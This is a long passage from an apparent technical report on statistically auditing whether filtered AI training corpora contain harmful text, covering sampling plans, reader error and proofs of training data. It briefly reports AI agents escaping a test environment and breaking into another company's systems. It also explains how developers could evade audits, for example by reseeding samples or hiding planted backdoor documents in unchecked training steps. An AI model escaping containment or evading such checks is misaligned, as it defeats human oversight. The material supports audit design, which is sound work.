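No formula gives n and c directly, but a short search finds them. Klie and colleagues describe one that starts at c = 0. For each c, the auditor works out the largest sample with which a pile at the tolerable rate still passes 95% of the time, and the smallest with which a pile at the rejectable rate fails 95% of the time. If the largest is below the smallest, no sample size works, and the auditor tries the next c. For limits of 0.01% and 0.1%, the search ends at c = 2:

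| Acceptance number c | Largest n that protects a pile at 0.01% | Smallest n that stops a pile at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 512 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 3,550 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 8,180 | about 6,290 |

Any sample between about 6,290 and 8,180 documents meets both limits, so the cheapest plan is about n = 6,300 with c = 2.

An operating characteristic curve shows the probability that a pile passes this plan at each true rate. At a true rate of 0.05%, for example, the expected number of harmful documents in the sample is m = 6,300 × 0.0005 = 3.15. By the Poisson formula, the sample contains none with probability e^(−3.15), or 4.3%, exactly one with probability 13.5% and exactly two with probability 21.3%, so the pile passes 39% of the time. Repeating the calculation at other rates gives the rest of the curve. The table gives the results for four plans, all with a 5% consumer's risk at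 0.1%.

| True rate | n = 2,995, c = 0 | n = 6,300, c = 2 | n = 9,200, c = 4 | n = 31,420, c = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 97% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 87% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 39% | 51% | 95% |
| 0.08% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

A larger sample makes the curve steeper. Almost all of the extra reading in the last column serves to protect piles between 0.01% and 0.05%, so it benefits the developer more than the public.

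The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues had a residual-harm rate of 0.02% on one set of assumptions and 0.08% on another. With a sample of 9,200 documents and c = 4, the retained pile would pass 96% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second. A pile with a rate between the tolerable and rejectable limits may pass or fail, and 0.08% is close to the rejectable rate. A developer might object that the pile should pass in either case, because a model trained on it did no better than chance on the cloze questions. The developer could then argue for a higher rejectable rate, or raise the tolerable rate to 0.08% and have people read more documents.

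A rough formula gives the price of narrowing the gap. When both risks are 5% and both rates are small,

n ≈ 2.7 / (√p₂ − √p₁)².

The approximation gives about 31,500 documents for 0.05% against 0.1%, close to the exact answer of about 31,400. It is somewhat low when the limits are far apart, giving 5,800 instead of 6,300 for 0.01% against 0.1%. Separating 0.08% from 0.1% takes about 243,000 documents, or two years of one reader's time, and separating 0.099% from 0.101% takes about 27 million.

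### Reading in stages

The result of a sample is often clear well before readers finish it. If the first 5,000 documents contain nothing harmful, the pile will almost certainly pass, and if they contain ten harmful ones, it has already failed. Double and sequential sampling plans reduce the reading by stopping early in such cases.

In a double plan, readers take a first sample, and the auditor passes the pile if it contains very few harmful documents, fails it if it contains many, and orders a second sample only if the result is in between. For limits of 0.02% and 0.1%, two samples of 5,160 documents each are enough. The pile passes at once if the first sample contains no more than one harmful document and fails at once if it contains five or more. If it contains two, three or four, readers take the second sample, and the pile passes if the two samples together contain no more than four.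 Both risks are just under 5%. Dodge and Romig noticed that people like a plan that offers a second chance. Their 1941 tables put the usual saving from double sampling at 10% to 50%, with the largest savings for large lots of good quality.

Sequential plans have no fixed sample size. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis met the underlying problem as wartime analysts at Columbia University, as Coleman recounts in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, and Abraham Wald solved it with the sequential probability ratio test. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the theory. After each document, the auditor calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at the rejectable rate than at the tolerable rate. If x of the n documents read so far were harmful, this ratio is

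L = (p₂ / p₁)^x · ((1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁))^(n − x).

With limits of 0.02% and 0.1%, each harmful document multiplies L by 5 and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.9992. The auditor fails the pile if L reaches 20 and passes it if L falls to 1/20. Otherwise, the readers continue. At the tolerable rate, L averages 1 however long the reading goes on, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The same argument applied to 1/L limits the consumer's risk to 5%.

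Under this rule, a pile passes after 3,743 documents if none is harmful, and each harmful document found adds about 2,010 to that number. It fails if two harmful documents turn up among the first 280, or three among the first 2,290. To avoid the arithmetic, inspectors can plot the number of harmful documents on a chart with two parallel lines and stop when the count crosses either line. Accendo Reliability gives the equations for the lines.

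The table compares the average amount of reading under the three kinds of plan for limits of 0.02% and 0.1%. The sequential figures are approximate.

| True rate | Single plan | Double plan | Sequential plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,200 | 5,200 | 3,700 |
| 0.01% | 9,200 | 5,600 | 4,600 |
| 0.02% | 9,200 | 6,600 | 5,900 |
| 0.05% | 9,200 | 8,300 | 8,300 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 7,100 | 4,000 |

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among all tests with the same two risks, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average when the true rate is at either limit. The proof doesn't cover rates between the limits, where the saving is smallest. An unlucky audit of a pile near 0.05% could run well past 9,200 documents. The plans in the ISO standard therefore have a maximum sample size, and their risks are calculated to allow for it. For very good lots, ISO gives the largest saving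 as 85% for sequential plans and 37% for double plans.

ISO also lists practical drawbacks. Inspectors misunderstand sequential rules more easily, and they can't schedule their work exactly because they don't know when it will end. Drawing items one at a time can also be expensive in a factory. A corpus avoids this last problem because a program can draw 30,000 documents in random order at the start, and readers can work down the list. If several people read at once, the auditor can check L after every 500 documents, which never raises either risk above 5% and adds at most 499 unnecessary readings. But the auditor must choose the type of plan before anyone starts reading. ISO forbids switching partway through because choosing the rule after seeing some results can change the risks drastically.

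### Deciding and estimating

Deciding whether a rate is acceptable can take much less reading than estimating it. Klie and colleagues compared the two for checking human labels on training data, and found that deciding by acceptance sampling could take up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating with a confidence interval.

That figure is for an assumed batch of 1,000 items and two sets of limits. The strict set separated error rates of 1% and 3% with risks of 1% and 10%, and the relaxed set separated 2% and 5% with risks of 5% and 20%. The competing interval had to be accurate to within one percentage point in the strict case and two in the relaxed case. The plan that saved about half was sequential, and its sample could grow no larger than the single sample.

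A single plan saved much less, and sometimes nothing. Klie and colleagues also simulated audits of IMDB, a set of film reviews in which 2.01% of the labels were wrong. Under the relaxed limits, the capped sequential plan needed 155 inspections on average and the single plan 305. The interval needed 260 if the planner assumed an error rate of 2%, and 501 if they assumed 5%. The true rate lay between the two strict limits, and the sequential plan's average under those limits rose to 462.

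At the rates that matter for a filtered corpus, the comparison depends even more on what the planner assumes. An interval with a margin of error of 0.04 percentage points, half the distance between 0.02% and 0.1%, requires about 4,800 documents if the true rate is 0.02% and 24,000 if it is 0.1%. The single plan requires 9,200 in both cases. "Up to 50%" fairly describes what sequential plans can save on common errors, but it doesn't justify halving a corpus audit's budget.

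An auditor who uses a single plan can also report an estimate without reading more documents, which gives outsiders much more information than a pass alone. If the sample of 9,200 contains four harmful documents, the pile passes, the estimated rate is 0.043%, and the 95% upper bound is just under 0.1%.

### The probability that a passed pile is bad

A consumer's risk of 5% means that a pile at the rejectable rate has a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that a pile that has passed has a 5% chance of being bad, or a 95% chance of being good, though the two are easy to confuse. Klie and colleagues also misstate the risk when they write that the error rate of an accepted batch is below the tolerable rate with a probability equal to the consumer's risk. If that were true, a stricter test would make an accepted batch less likely to be good.

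The share of passed piles that are bad depends on how many bad piles go into the audit. Suppose auditors test 100 piles with 9,200 documents and c = 4, and each pile has a rate of either 0.02% (good) or 0.1% (bad). If 20 of the piles are bad, about 77 good ones and one bad one pass, so just over 1% of the passed piles are bad. If 80 are bad, about 19 good ones and four bad ones pass, and the share is 17%. If 99 are bad, the share is 83%, although the consumer's risk is below 5% in all three cases.

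In 1929, Dodge and Romig acknowledged that a buyer would prefer a limit on the share of delivered lots that are bad. But nobody could promise one without knowing how often the factory would submit bad lots, and they thought a guess might mislead. So they settled for a guarantee that holds however badly the factory performs. The same reasoning suits an outside audit of a developer whose filter nobody else has tested.

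The developer, who must decide whether to train on the pile, can reasonably use other evidence too. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give the example of a new X-ray dye. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye had one. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's known risk. If doctors begin by expecting the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and very probably no more than five times as risky, the 95% upper limit falls to 0.11%.

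Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating a supposedly neutral starting assumption as if it involved no choice. Two common neutral assumptions give different upper limits on the defect rate when a sample contains no defects. If all 2,995 documents in a sample are harmless, the limit is 0.1% under one assumption and about 0.064% under the other. An auditor who reports a probability that the pile is good should therefore publish the starting assumption used to calculate it.

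An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate in later calculations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use the rule of three to assign frequencies to some side effects, which can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. For a corpus, the same mistake can make a weak filter look safe. Suppose an audit shows that less than 0.1% of a retained pile is harmful, and a model trained on that pile does not learn the subject. Another developer might conclude that 0.1% is a harmless rate. But the true rate could have been 0.01%, in which case the experiment gives no reason to think that ten times as much harmful text would be safe. Because a bound that is cautious for one purpose can be reckless for another, Winkler and colleagues' general advice is to report the whole range of plausible rates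 and how likely each one is.

### Trying again after a failure

If a developer adjusts the filter and tests again after a pile fails, a bad pile gets another chance to pass by luck. If the pile stays at the rejectable rate and the auditor draws a new sample each time, the probability that it has passed at least once is 23% after five attempts and 51% after fourteen. These probabilities are the same whether the developer did nothing between attempts or made changes to the filter that didn't work. If a report mentions only the final, successful test, readers can't distinguish it from a report on a good pile.

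Extending the sample after finding a harmful document is a subtler version of the same mistake. Suppose an auditor plans to read 2,995 documents and allow no harmful ones, but readers find one. A plan to read 4,742 documents and allow one would also have been valid, so the auditor has them read on to that number. If they find a second, they continue to 6,294, then to about 7,750 after a third and 9,150 after a fourth. Each plan has a consumer's risk of 5% on its own, but the risk is about 12% for an auditor prepared to go through all five.

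Testing a changed filter on the old sample is even worse. Suppose readers find 12 harmful documents among 9,200, and the developer adds keywords that catch those 12. The old sample now contains no harmful documents, so the pile is certain to pass, even if the new keywords removed few other harmful documents. Every changed pile needs a new random sample, which the developer must not see before finalizing the filter.

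Military purchasers have long limited retests. *MIL-PRF-19500P*, a US specification for semiconductor devices, lets a manufacturer resubmit a failed lot only once, and only if analysis of the failed devices points to a defect that screening the whole lot again can remove. The second sample must be twice as large, with no further failures. If an auditor applied this rule to the plan of 2,995 documents and c = 0, readers would have to find nothing harmful in 5,990 documents on the second attempt. A pile still at 0.1% would pass that test only 0.25% of the time, so the total consumer's risk would rise from 5% to just 5.2%. But the producer's risk would be high, because a pile that the developer had improved to 0.01% would still fail the second test 45% of the time.

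A more flexible remedy is to split the consumer's risk across several attempts in advance. The chance that a bad pile passes at least one attempt is at most the sum of its chances of passing each one. A developer who wants up to three attempts can therefore allow a third of 5%, or 1.67%, for each. With limits of 0.02% and 0.1% and the producer's risk still at 5% per attempt, the plan grows from about 9,200 documents with c = 4 to about 12,320 with c = 5, so every attempt, including the first, requires about a third more reading.

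If nobody knows how many attempts the developer will need, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the corpus on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous figure on each later attempt. The total never exceeds 5%. For a plan with c = 0 and a limit of 0.1%, the first three samples would be about 3,690, 4,380 and 5,070 documents, and each later sample would be about 690 documents larger than the one before.

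The sequential test already allows for repeated looks at the same pile because its guarantee is anytime-valid, which means it holds no matter when or why the auditor stops to check the results. If the money runs out after 3,000 documents, readers can resume months later, provided the auditor keeps every earlier result in L and nobody has changed the pile. In exchange for this flexibility, a pass with no harmful documents takes 3,743 readings, about 25% more than the 2,995 in the plan with c = 0. When the developer changes the filter, the auditor has to restart L from 1 with a new sample and still has to divide the consumer's risk between the versions. For three versions, L would have to fall to 1/60 before a pile could pass, which takes 5,115 documents if none of them is harmful.

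## Drawing a sample that represents the corpus

The plan to read 9,200 documents and allow at most four harmful ones works only if the auditor has defined a harmful document and drawn the sample from the text the model learns from. Both are difficult because documents vary in length from a few words to a whole book, training repeats some and skips others, and the developer usually holds the only copy of the list of documents.

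### Documents, passages and tokens

A harmless document can contain a harmful paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford measured how often documents mix medical and non-medical text, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained a classifier to label every token in a collection of educational web pages as medical or not. It found no medical tokens in 23% of the documents. Another 40% had some, but no more than 10%, and the remaining 37% were more than 10% medical. A second classifier, which judged whole documents, flagged 18% of them as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

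Weapons-related biology is much rarer than medicine, so traces of it will appear in far fewer documents. But even short passages can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from the odd French phrase in English pages. In their own experiments, removing individual medical tokens impaired the prediction of medical text far more than removing whole documents did. Their largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Medical passages in the retained documents probably explain much of that gap.

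A pile can pass or fail depending on the unit that readers check. Suppose that, of every 10,000 documents in a pile, one is harmful throughout and nine are otherwise harmless articles with a single harmful stretch of 60 tokens. Each document has 1,200 tokens, or six passages of 200 tokens. The last column gives the pile's chance of passing if readers check 9,200 units and the auditor allows up to four harmful ones.

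| What the auditor counts | Harmful share | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with any harmful passage | 0.1% | 5% |
| Documents that are mostly harmful | 0.01% | 99.7% |
| Passages of 200 tokens | 0.025% | 92% |
| Single tokens | 0.0145% | 99% |

For specialist knowledge, the first definition is the safest, because one paragraph can contain an entire laboratory method. It also matches the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues, which discards a document if any chunk scores too high. An auditor who counted only documents that are mostly harmful would record many of that classifier's correct removals as mistakes. If readers mark where each harmful passage begins and ends, the auditor can calculate all four rates from the same readings, but the verdict must still use the definition the auditor chose beforehand.

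### Sampling by what the model sees

Financial auditors who check a company's invoices often use monetary-unit sampling. They treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate item, draw dollars at random and examine the invoices those dollars belong to. A $10,000 invoice is therefore 100 times as likely to be sampled as a $100 one, which makes sense because an error in the larger invoice can distort the accounts 100 times as much.

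A corpus auditor can draw tokens in the same way, counting a document's tokens again each time training repeats it. Take a corpus of five documents:

| Document | Tokens | Times in training | Tokens seen in training | Chance per draw, by document | Chance per draw, by training token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News item | 600 | 1 | 600 | 20% | 5% |
| Blog post | 2,400 | 1 | 2,400 | 20% | 20% |
| Maths exercise | 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 20% | 10% |
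| Academic paper | 7,200 | 1 | 7,200 | 20% | 60% |
| Recipe | 600 | 1 | 600 | 20% | 5% |

The auditor lays the documents end to end, including four copies of the maths exercise, and numbers the tokens from 1 to 12,000. If the auditor randomly draws token 3,500, a reader checks the maths exercise, which covers tokens 3,001 to 4,200. If only the academic paper is harmful, the harmful share is 20% of the documents but 60% of the training tokens.

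The difference is large in real corpora too. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the number of documents and tokens from each source in its training mix. Scientific PDFs were 2.2% of the documents and 13.6% of the tokens. A sample of 9,200 would include about 200 of them if the auditor drew documents, and about 1,250 if the auditor drew tokens. Repeating some text and leaving out other text also changes each source's share. Olmo's developers trained on a set of mathematical web pages about 4.5 times over and left out much of the ordinary web text, so the set's share rose from 0.4% of the tokens they had collected to 2.6% of the tokens they trained on. An auditor who sampled the collected text would read only about a seventh as much of the set as one who sampled the text used in training.

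Some developers already record the numbers this requires. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps one document from each group of near-copies, records the group's size and uses it to set how often the document is repeated in training. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of Portuguese web pages, stores a suggested repetition weight with each document. But the auditor needs the weights actually used in training, and developers who train on this collection can ignore the suggested ones.

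Token weighting suits harms that grow with the amount of text a model trains on. It works poorly for planted documents, because their effect in the backdoor experiments depended on how many there were. It also slightly overstates the effect of repetition, since a model learns less from training on one page four times than from training on four different pages.

The limits must use the same unit as the sample. The candidate limits of 0.02% and 0.1% were shares of documents, and the strong filter's rate by tokens is probably lower than its rate by documents. A document passes that filter if it contains fewer than two listed terms, which is more likely for a short document than a long one. For the same reason, the discarded documents are probably longer than average, so the 8.42% of documents that the filter removes may contain much more than 8.42% of the text.

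### One verdict or several

Treating an entire corpus as one lot, with a single verdict, is cheap, but it can hide a bad part. In the later stage of training by O'Brien and colleagues, the corpus had about 89 million documents before filtering, in a mix very different from the web pages of the main stage:

| Source in the later stage | Documents | Share of documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
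| Web pages | 20.5 million | 23% | 50% |
| Flan (instructions and answers) | 28.6 million | 32% | 17% |
| Academic papers | 31.1 million | 35% | 23% |
| Wikipedia | 6.2 million | 7% | 7% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 2.5 million | 3% | 3% |

Academic papers are the most likely place to find dangerous biology, but they make up only about 6% of the documents in the two stages combined. Suppose their share is the same after filtering, and that 0.5% of the retained papers are harmful (five times the rejectable rate), compared with 0.02% of everything else. The overall rate is then 0.049%, and the combined corpus passes slightly more than half the time. If the auditor instead draws 9,200 documents from the academic papers alone, the papers are almost certain to fail.

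Each training stage should also be judged separately. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective, so a clean final stage can't make up for harmful text in the main one. Dividing the corpus by language also makes sense, because an English keyword list will miss most harmful text in Armenian.

Judging each lot separately takes much more reading, because a small lot needs almost as large a sample as a big one. Treating the main stage as one lot and the later stage as five, with a few tiny science sets added to the academic papers, gives six lots. Each needs a sample of 9,200 documents, so people must read 55,200 in total. At a minute per document, that takes 920 hours, compared with 153 for a single lot.

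More verdicts also mean more chances of error, and the right correction depends on what happens after a failure. If the developer can train only when all six lots pass, a single bad lot still has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the consumer's risk needs no adjustment. The producer's risk does need one, because six lots at the tolerable rate have a 21% chance of at least one false failure, and twenty have a 55% chance. To hold the total risk at 5% across six lots, the auditor limits each lot's risk to a sixth of that, or 0.83%, which raises the plan to about 13,150 documents with c = 7.

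If the developer instead drops the failed lots and trains on the others, a false failure removes only one lot, but the chance that a bad lot passes grows with the number of bad lots. When all six lots are at the rejectable rate, the chance that at least one passes is 26%. Limiting that chance to 5% requires reading about 14,900 documents per lot with c = 6, or 89,400 in all.

Some small lots don't need such strict limits. If 1% of the Wikipedia articles were harmful, they would number about 62,000, a sixth of what the 0.1% limit allows in the main retained pile. Distinguishing a harmful rate of 0.2% from one of 1% takes only 920 readings. The academic papers should keep the stricter limit because a failure there is more likely and more serious. An auditor who can read only enough documents for one verdict should at least report the findings by source. In a combined sample of 9,200, about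 550 documents would be academic papers, and three harmful ones among them would be a clear warning even if the corpus passed.

### Documents that resemble each other

Reading a second page from the same website often adds less information than reading a page from a new one. If the first page of a virology blog is harmful, the next one may well be too. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

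design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of documents the readers take from each site and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the documents on one site are. When harm is rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second document from a site is harmful, given that the first one is. Dividing the number of documents read by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose readers check 20 documents from each of 500 sites, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so 10,000 readings are worth only about 2,100 independent ones. If none of the documents is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.14%, where 10,000 independent readings would give 0.03%. Spreading the same work over more sites recovers most of the loss:

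| Documents per site | Sites | Design effect | Effective readings out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 1.2 | 8,333 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.8 | 5,556 |
| 20 | 500 | 4.8 | 2,083 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.8 | 481 |

The loss comes from choosing sites first and documents second. An auditor can avoid it, however clustered the corpus is, by drawing each document individually at random from the complete list. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) describes an Armenian corpus in which one news site supplies 17% of the documents. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 1,700 pages from that site. These pages need no correction because they match the site's share of the corpus. The result applies only to that corpus, though, and another with a smaller share from that site could have a very different rate.

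The way a corpus is stored can also introduce clustering. Developers keep a large corpus in thousands of files, and reading 100 documents from each of 100 files is much more convenient than opening 10,000 files to read one from each. This does no harm if the documents were shuffled thoroughly before being split into files. But if the files follow the order of the crawl, neighbouring documents often come from the same site, and the design effect could be over 20.

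Near-copies are an extreme case, with ρ close to 1. They are common in raw web text. *Olmo 3* reports removing 75% of its web documents as duplicates. Cleaned collections can also contain many. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) notes that FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, still has a substantial number because its makers deduplicated each web snapshot separately. Drawing documents one at a time still gives a valid rate, since a page with 1,000 copies in the training data should count 1,000 times.

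An auditor can learn almost nothing from a sample about how much of a corpus is duplicated. In the Armenian corpus, the developers' software marked 22.4% of all documents as duplicates, but a check within a random 1% of the documents found only 449 duplicates among 57,801, or 0.8%, because most copies had no partner in the sample. When readers find a harmful document, the auditor should search the whole corpus for copies of it. Ten thousand copies of one harmful page add as much to the residual-harm rate as ten thousand different harmful pages, but a developer can delete the copies in an afternoon.

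### A list, a fingerprint and a seed

To draw a fair sample, an auditor needs a complete list of the documents in both piles, with each document's length, source, training stage and number of repetitions. The two piles must add up to the original corpus.

The developer also has to say which stage of processing counts as the original corpus. *Olmo 3* describes early cleaning steps that cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, including one that blocks addresses with spam and adult content. If an audit covers the removal of sexual material, the pages blocked at that step belong with the discarded documents, even if the developer considers the step routine cleaning.

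Next, the developer fixes the list with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the text produces a different string. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains how to extend this to a whole dataset with a Merkle tree. A program hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any document changes the root, and the developer can publish the root without revealing any text. To prove that a particular document was in the corpus, the developer supplies one hash for each level of the tree, or 29 hashes for 410 million documents. The entry for each document should include its repetition count and its pile, so that changing either one would also change the root.

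The random seed, the number from which a program generates the whole sample, is drawn only after that. A developer who knew the seed earlier could work out which 9,200 documents the readers would see, clean those and leave the rest. The seed should also come from an outside source, such as a public lottery on a date both sides agreed on in advance.

Deriving the seed from the fingerprint itself would fail for an audit. A pile at the rejectable rate passes one time in 20, so a developer with a decent classifier could add a space to one document, recalculate the seed, check the new sample and repeat until one passed. About 20 attempts would usually be enough. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses this method to fix the order in which a model trains on its data, but it works there because a cheat would have to find one useful order among an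 astronomical number.

The auditor, not the developer, runs the program that draws the sample, and keeps the code and random seed so that others can repeat the draw. If the developer can't produce a selected document, the auditor counts it as harmful, because otherwise the developer could hide harmful documents by claiming their files were corrupted.

### Getting access to the documents

Outside auditors rarely get the access this requires. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact their report. In six eight-hour days, three people could read 8,640 documents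 at a minute each, which is slightly fewer than they would need for one verdict on one pile.

A company's internal auditors start from a stronger position. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) cites their profession's norm of unrestricted access to data and records, but warns that access to highly sensitive material creates its own risks. This applies to the documents the filter discarded. If the filter works, they contain the most dangerous text in the corpus, gathered in one place, so sending copies to outside readers would be reckless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends secure environments where auditors can examine sensitive material but not remove it. For a corpus, this could be a locked room with a complete list of documents, a search tool and no internet connection. The auditor should bring the random seed and check the hashes with their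 own software.

### Proof that the model trained on the audited data

An audit is only useful if the developer trains the model on the corpus that was audited. The two can differ by accident. The data released with *Olmo 3*, for example, is a reconstruction of what the developers sampled during training, and other teams may keep less careful records. A dishonest developer could also deliberately give the auditor a different corpus.

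A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just seen, and Choi and colleagues use this to check a training record. The developer hands over the data, its order and copies of the model saved during training. The auditor tests whether each copy predicts the latest batch of text unusually well. The tests use about 1.3% as much computing power as the training, and in experiments with small models they exposed several kinds of forged record. But the auditor can't test text that the developer has hidden. Repeating parts of the training can reveal larger hidden additions, though Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small ones, such as the documents needed for a backdoor.

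Repeating the training exactly can detect hidden documents. Normally, two computers that run the same training step get slightly different results because they round numbers in a different order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences, which made training somewhat slower, and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and compare the result bit for bit. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the corpus lists, so a hidden document would change the result. No single computer can feasibly repeat the whole run, so the team wants many volunteers to check different steps.

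Spot checks, like random reading, can miss planted documents unless they cover every training step. The main training stage in O'Brien and colleagues' study had 119,209 steps with roughly 3,500 documents each. If an auditor could exactly repeat a random 1% of such steps, a developer who hid 250 planted documents in 250 different steps would escape detection 8% of the time. A developer who put them all in one step would escape 99% of the time, though nobody has shown that a backdoor would still work with the documents concentrated this way.

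Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have the developer's computer produce a signed record of every training step and repeat a random selection of steps during training. An auditor can then check that a given document was or was not used, and so could confirm that discarded documents were left out. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on its own machines, which is a strong assumption about a company with skilled engineers and a strong motive to tamper.

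Cryptographic proofs require less trust. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which the developer commits to the data and the model, proves that the model was trained on that data, and later gives auditors the results of calculations on the data without revealing it. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still take too much computation for routine training of large models, and one alternative is special hardware that certifies what it has run. Even with a practical proof, people would still have to read documents to judge them, so those documents couldn't stay hidden. Until one of these methods works for the largest models, the auditor can at least require the training software to log the hash of every document it loads, and compare the log with the published root. This catches honest mistakes and makes lying more complicated, but the auditor still has to rely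 on the developer's log.

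## Reading the documents: reviewer error and reading time

The plan to read 9,200 documents and allow four harmful ones assumes that readers flag every harmful document and no harmless ones, but real readers make both kinds of error. A reader's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful documents the reader flags, and specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless documents the reader passes. When harm is rare, readers with a specificity of 99% would fail every pile, and readers with a sensitivity of 70% would pass many piles that should fail.

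### How reader errors change the count

If a share p of a pile is harmful, readers rightly flag a share p·Se of the documents and wrongly flag a share (1 − p)(1 − Sp). In total they flag

p* = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp).

An auditor who knows both error rates can solve this for the true share:

p = (p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to correct for errors in diagnostic tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails when Se equals 1 − Sp. A reader with those rates flags harmful and harmless documents equally often, so the share of documents flagged doesn't depend on how many are harmful.

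The two kinds of error can also cancel out. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model, Zephyr, that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the true share, even though it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones. The formula gives the same result: 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43. But a reader with those error rates would flag 24% of a pile in which only 0.1% of the documents were hateful.

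If one document in 10,000 is harmful, readers who catch every harmful document but have a specificity of 99% will flag about 100 harmless documents for each harmful one, so only about 1% of their flags will be correct. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for this share, p·Se / (p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)), where p is the proportion of documents that are harmful, Se is the readers' sensitivity and Sp is their specificity.

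The correction is meant to subtract the false alarms, but chance alone can move the number of flags between about 81 and 121, which moves the corrected rate from below zero to 0.2%. The auditor also has to know the specificity almost exactly. If it is 98.9% and the auditor assumes 99%, the corrected rate averages 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. Measuring specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 3.8 million readings of documents already known to be harmless. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* adds that the accuracy figures must be unbiased for the application in question, so an auditor can't reuse figures from another project. When harm is rare, somebody has to check every flag instead of relying on the correction.

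An acceptance plan doesn't work without that check. At 99% specificity, readers wrongly flag about 92 of 9,200 documents, so even a perfectly clean pile fails. At 99.9% specificity, they wrongly flag about nine, and a pile at the tolerable rate of 0.02% passes only 1.5% of the time.

Misses are harder to deal with because rechecking flagged documents does not find them. When a sample contains no flags, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/n on p·Se, the share of documents that are harmful and that a reader would recognise. The limit on p itself is 3/(n·Se), or about 4.3/n at a sensitivity of 70%. The last column below shows how the plan of 9,200 documents with c = 4 performs if experts have removed all the false alarms.

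| Sensitivity | Limit after n documents without a flag | Chance that a pile at 0.1% passes the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3/n | 5% |
| 90% | 3.3/n | 8% |
| 70% | 4.3/n | 23% |
| 50% | 6/n | 51% |
| 27% | 11/n | 89% |

Dividing the sample size by the sensitivity restores both risks. At 70%, the plan grows to about 13,150 documents, still with c = 4.

### How far readers agree

A web corpus has no correct labels to check reviewers against, so researchers usually measure whether two readers agree. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had two Microsoft experts, each with more than five years' experience with such material, label 491 web pages. For each of five kinds of harm, the experts separated pages that promote it from pages that only discuss it. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.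 That is a good result for whole web pages, but a language model had already picked out most of these pages as possibly harmful.

Readers agree more about short texts. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators gave the same verdict on 94.4% of 500 prompts. Their kappa, another measure that allows for chance, was 0.82. These figures imply that about four in five of the prompts were harmful. Disagreement on 5.6% of prompts matters little when so many are harmful, but it is 56 times the 0.1% limit for specialist knowledge. Readers of ordinary web pages would disagree far less often, because most pages, such as recipes, are easy to tell apart from virology.

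The hardest judgements concern knowledge with both good and bad uses. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators scored 430 items on dual-use computer security. Pairs of annotators chose the same band 52.5% of the time and came within one band 86.8% of the time. If the line between harmful and harmless falls between two neighbouring bands, many verdicts will depend on who reads the document. Biologists may agree more or less often about dangerous biology, so an auditor should measure their agreement in a trial before relying on their verdicts.

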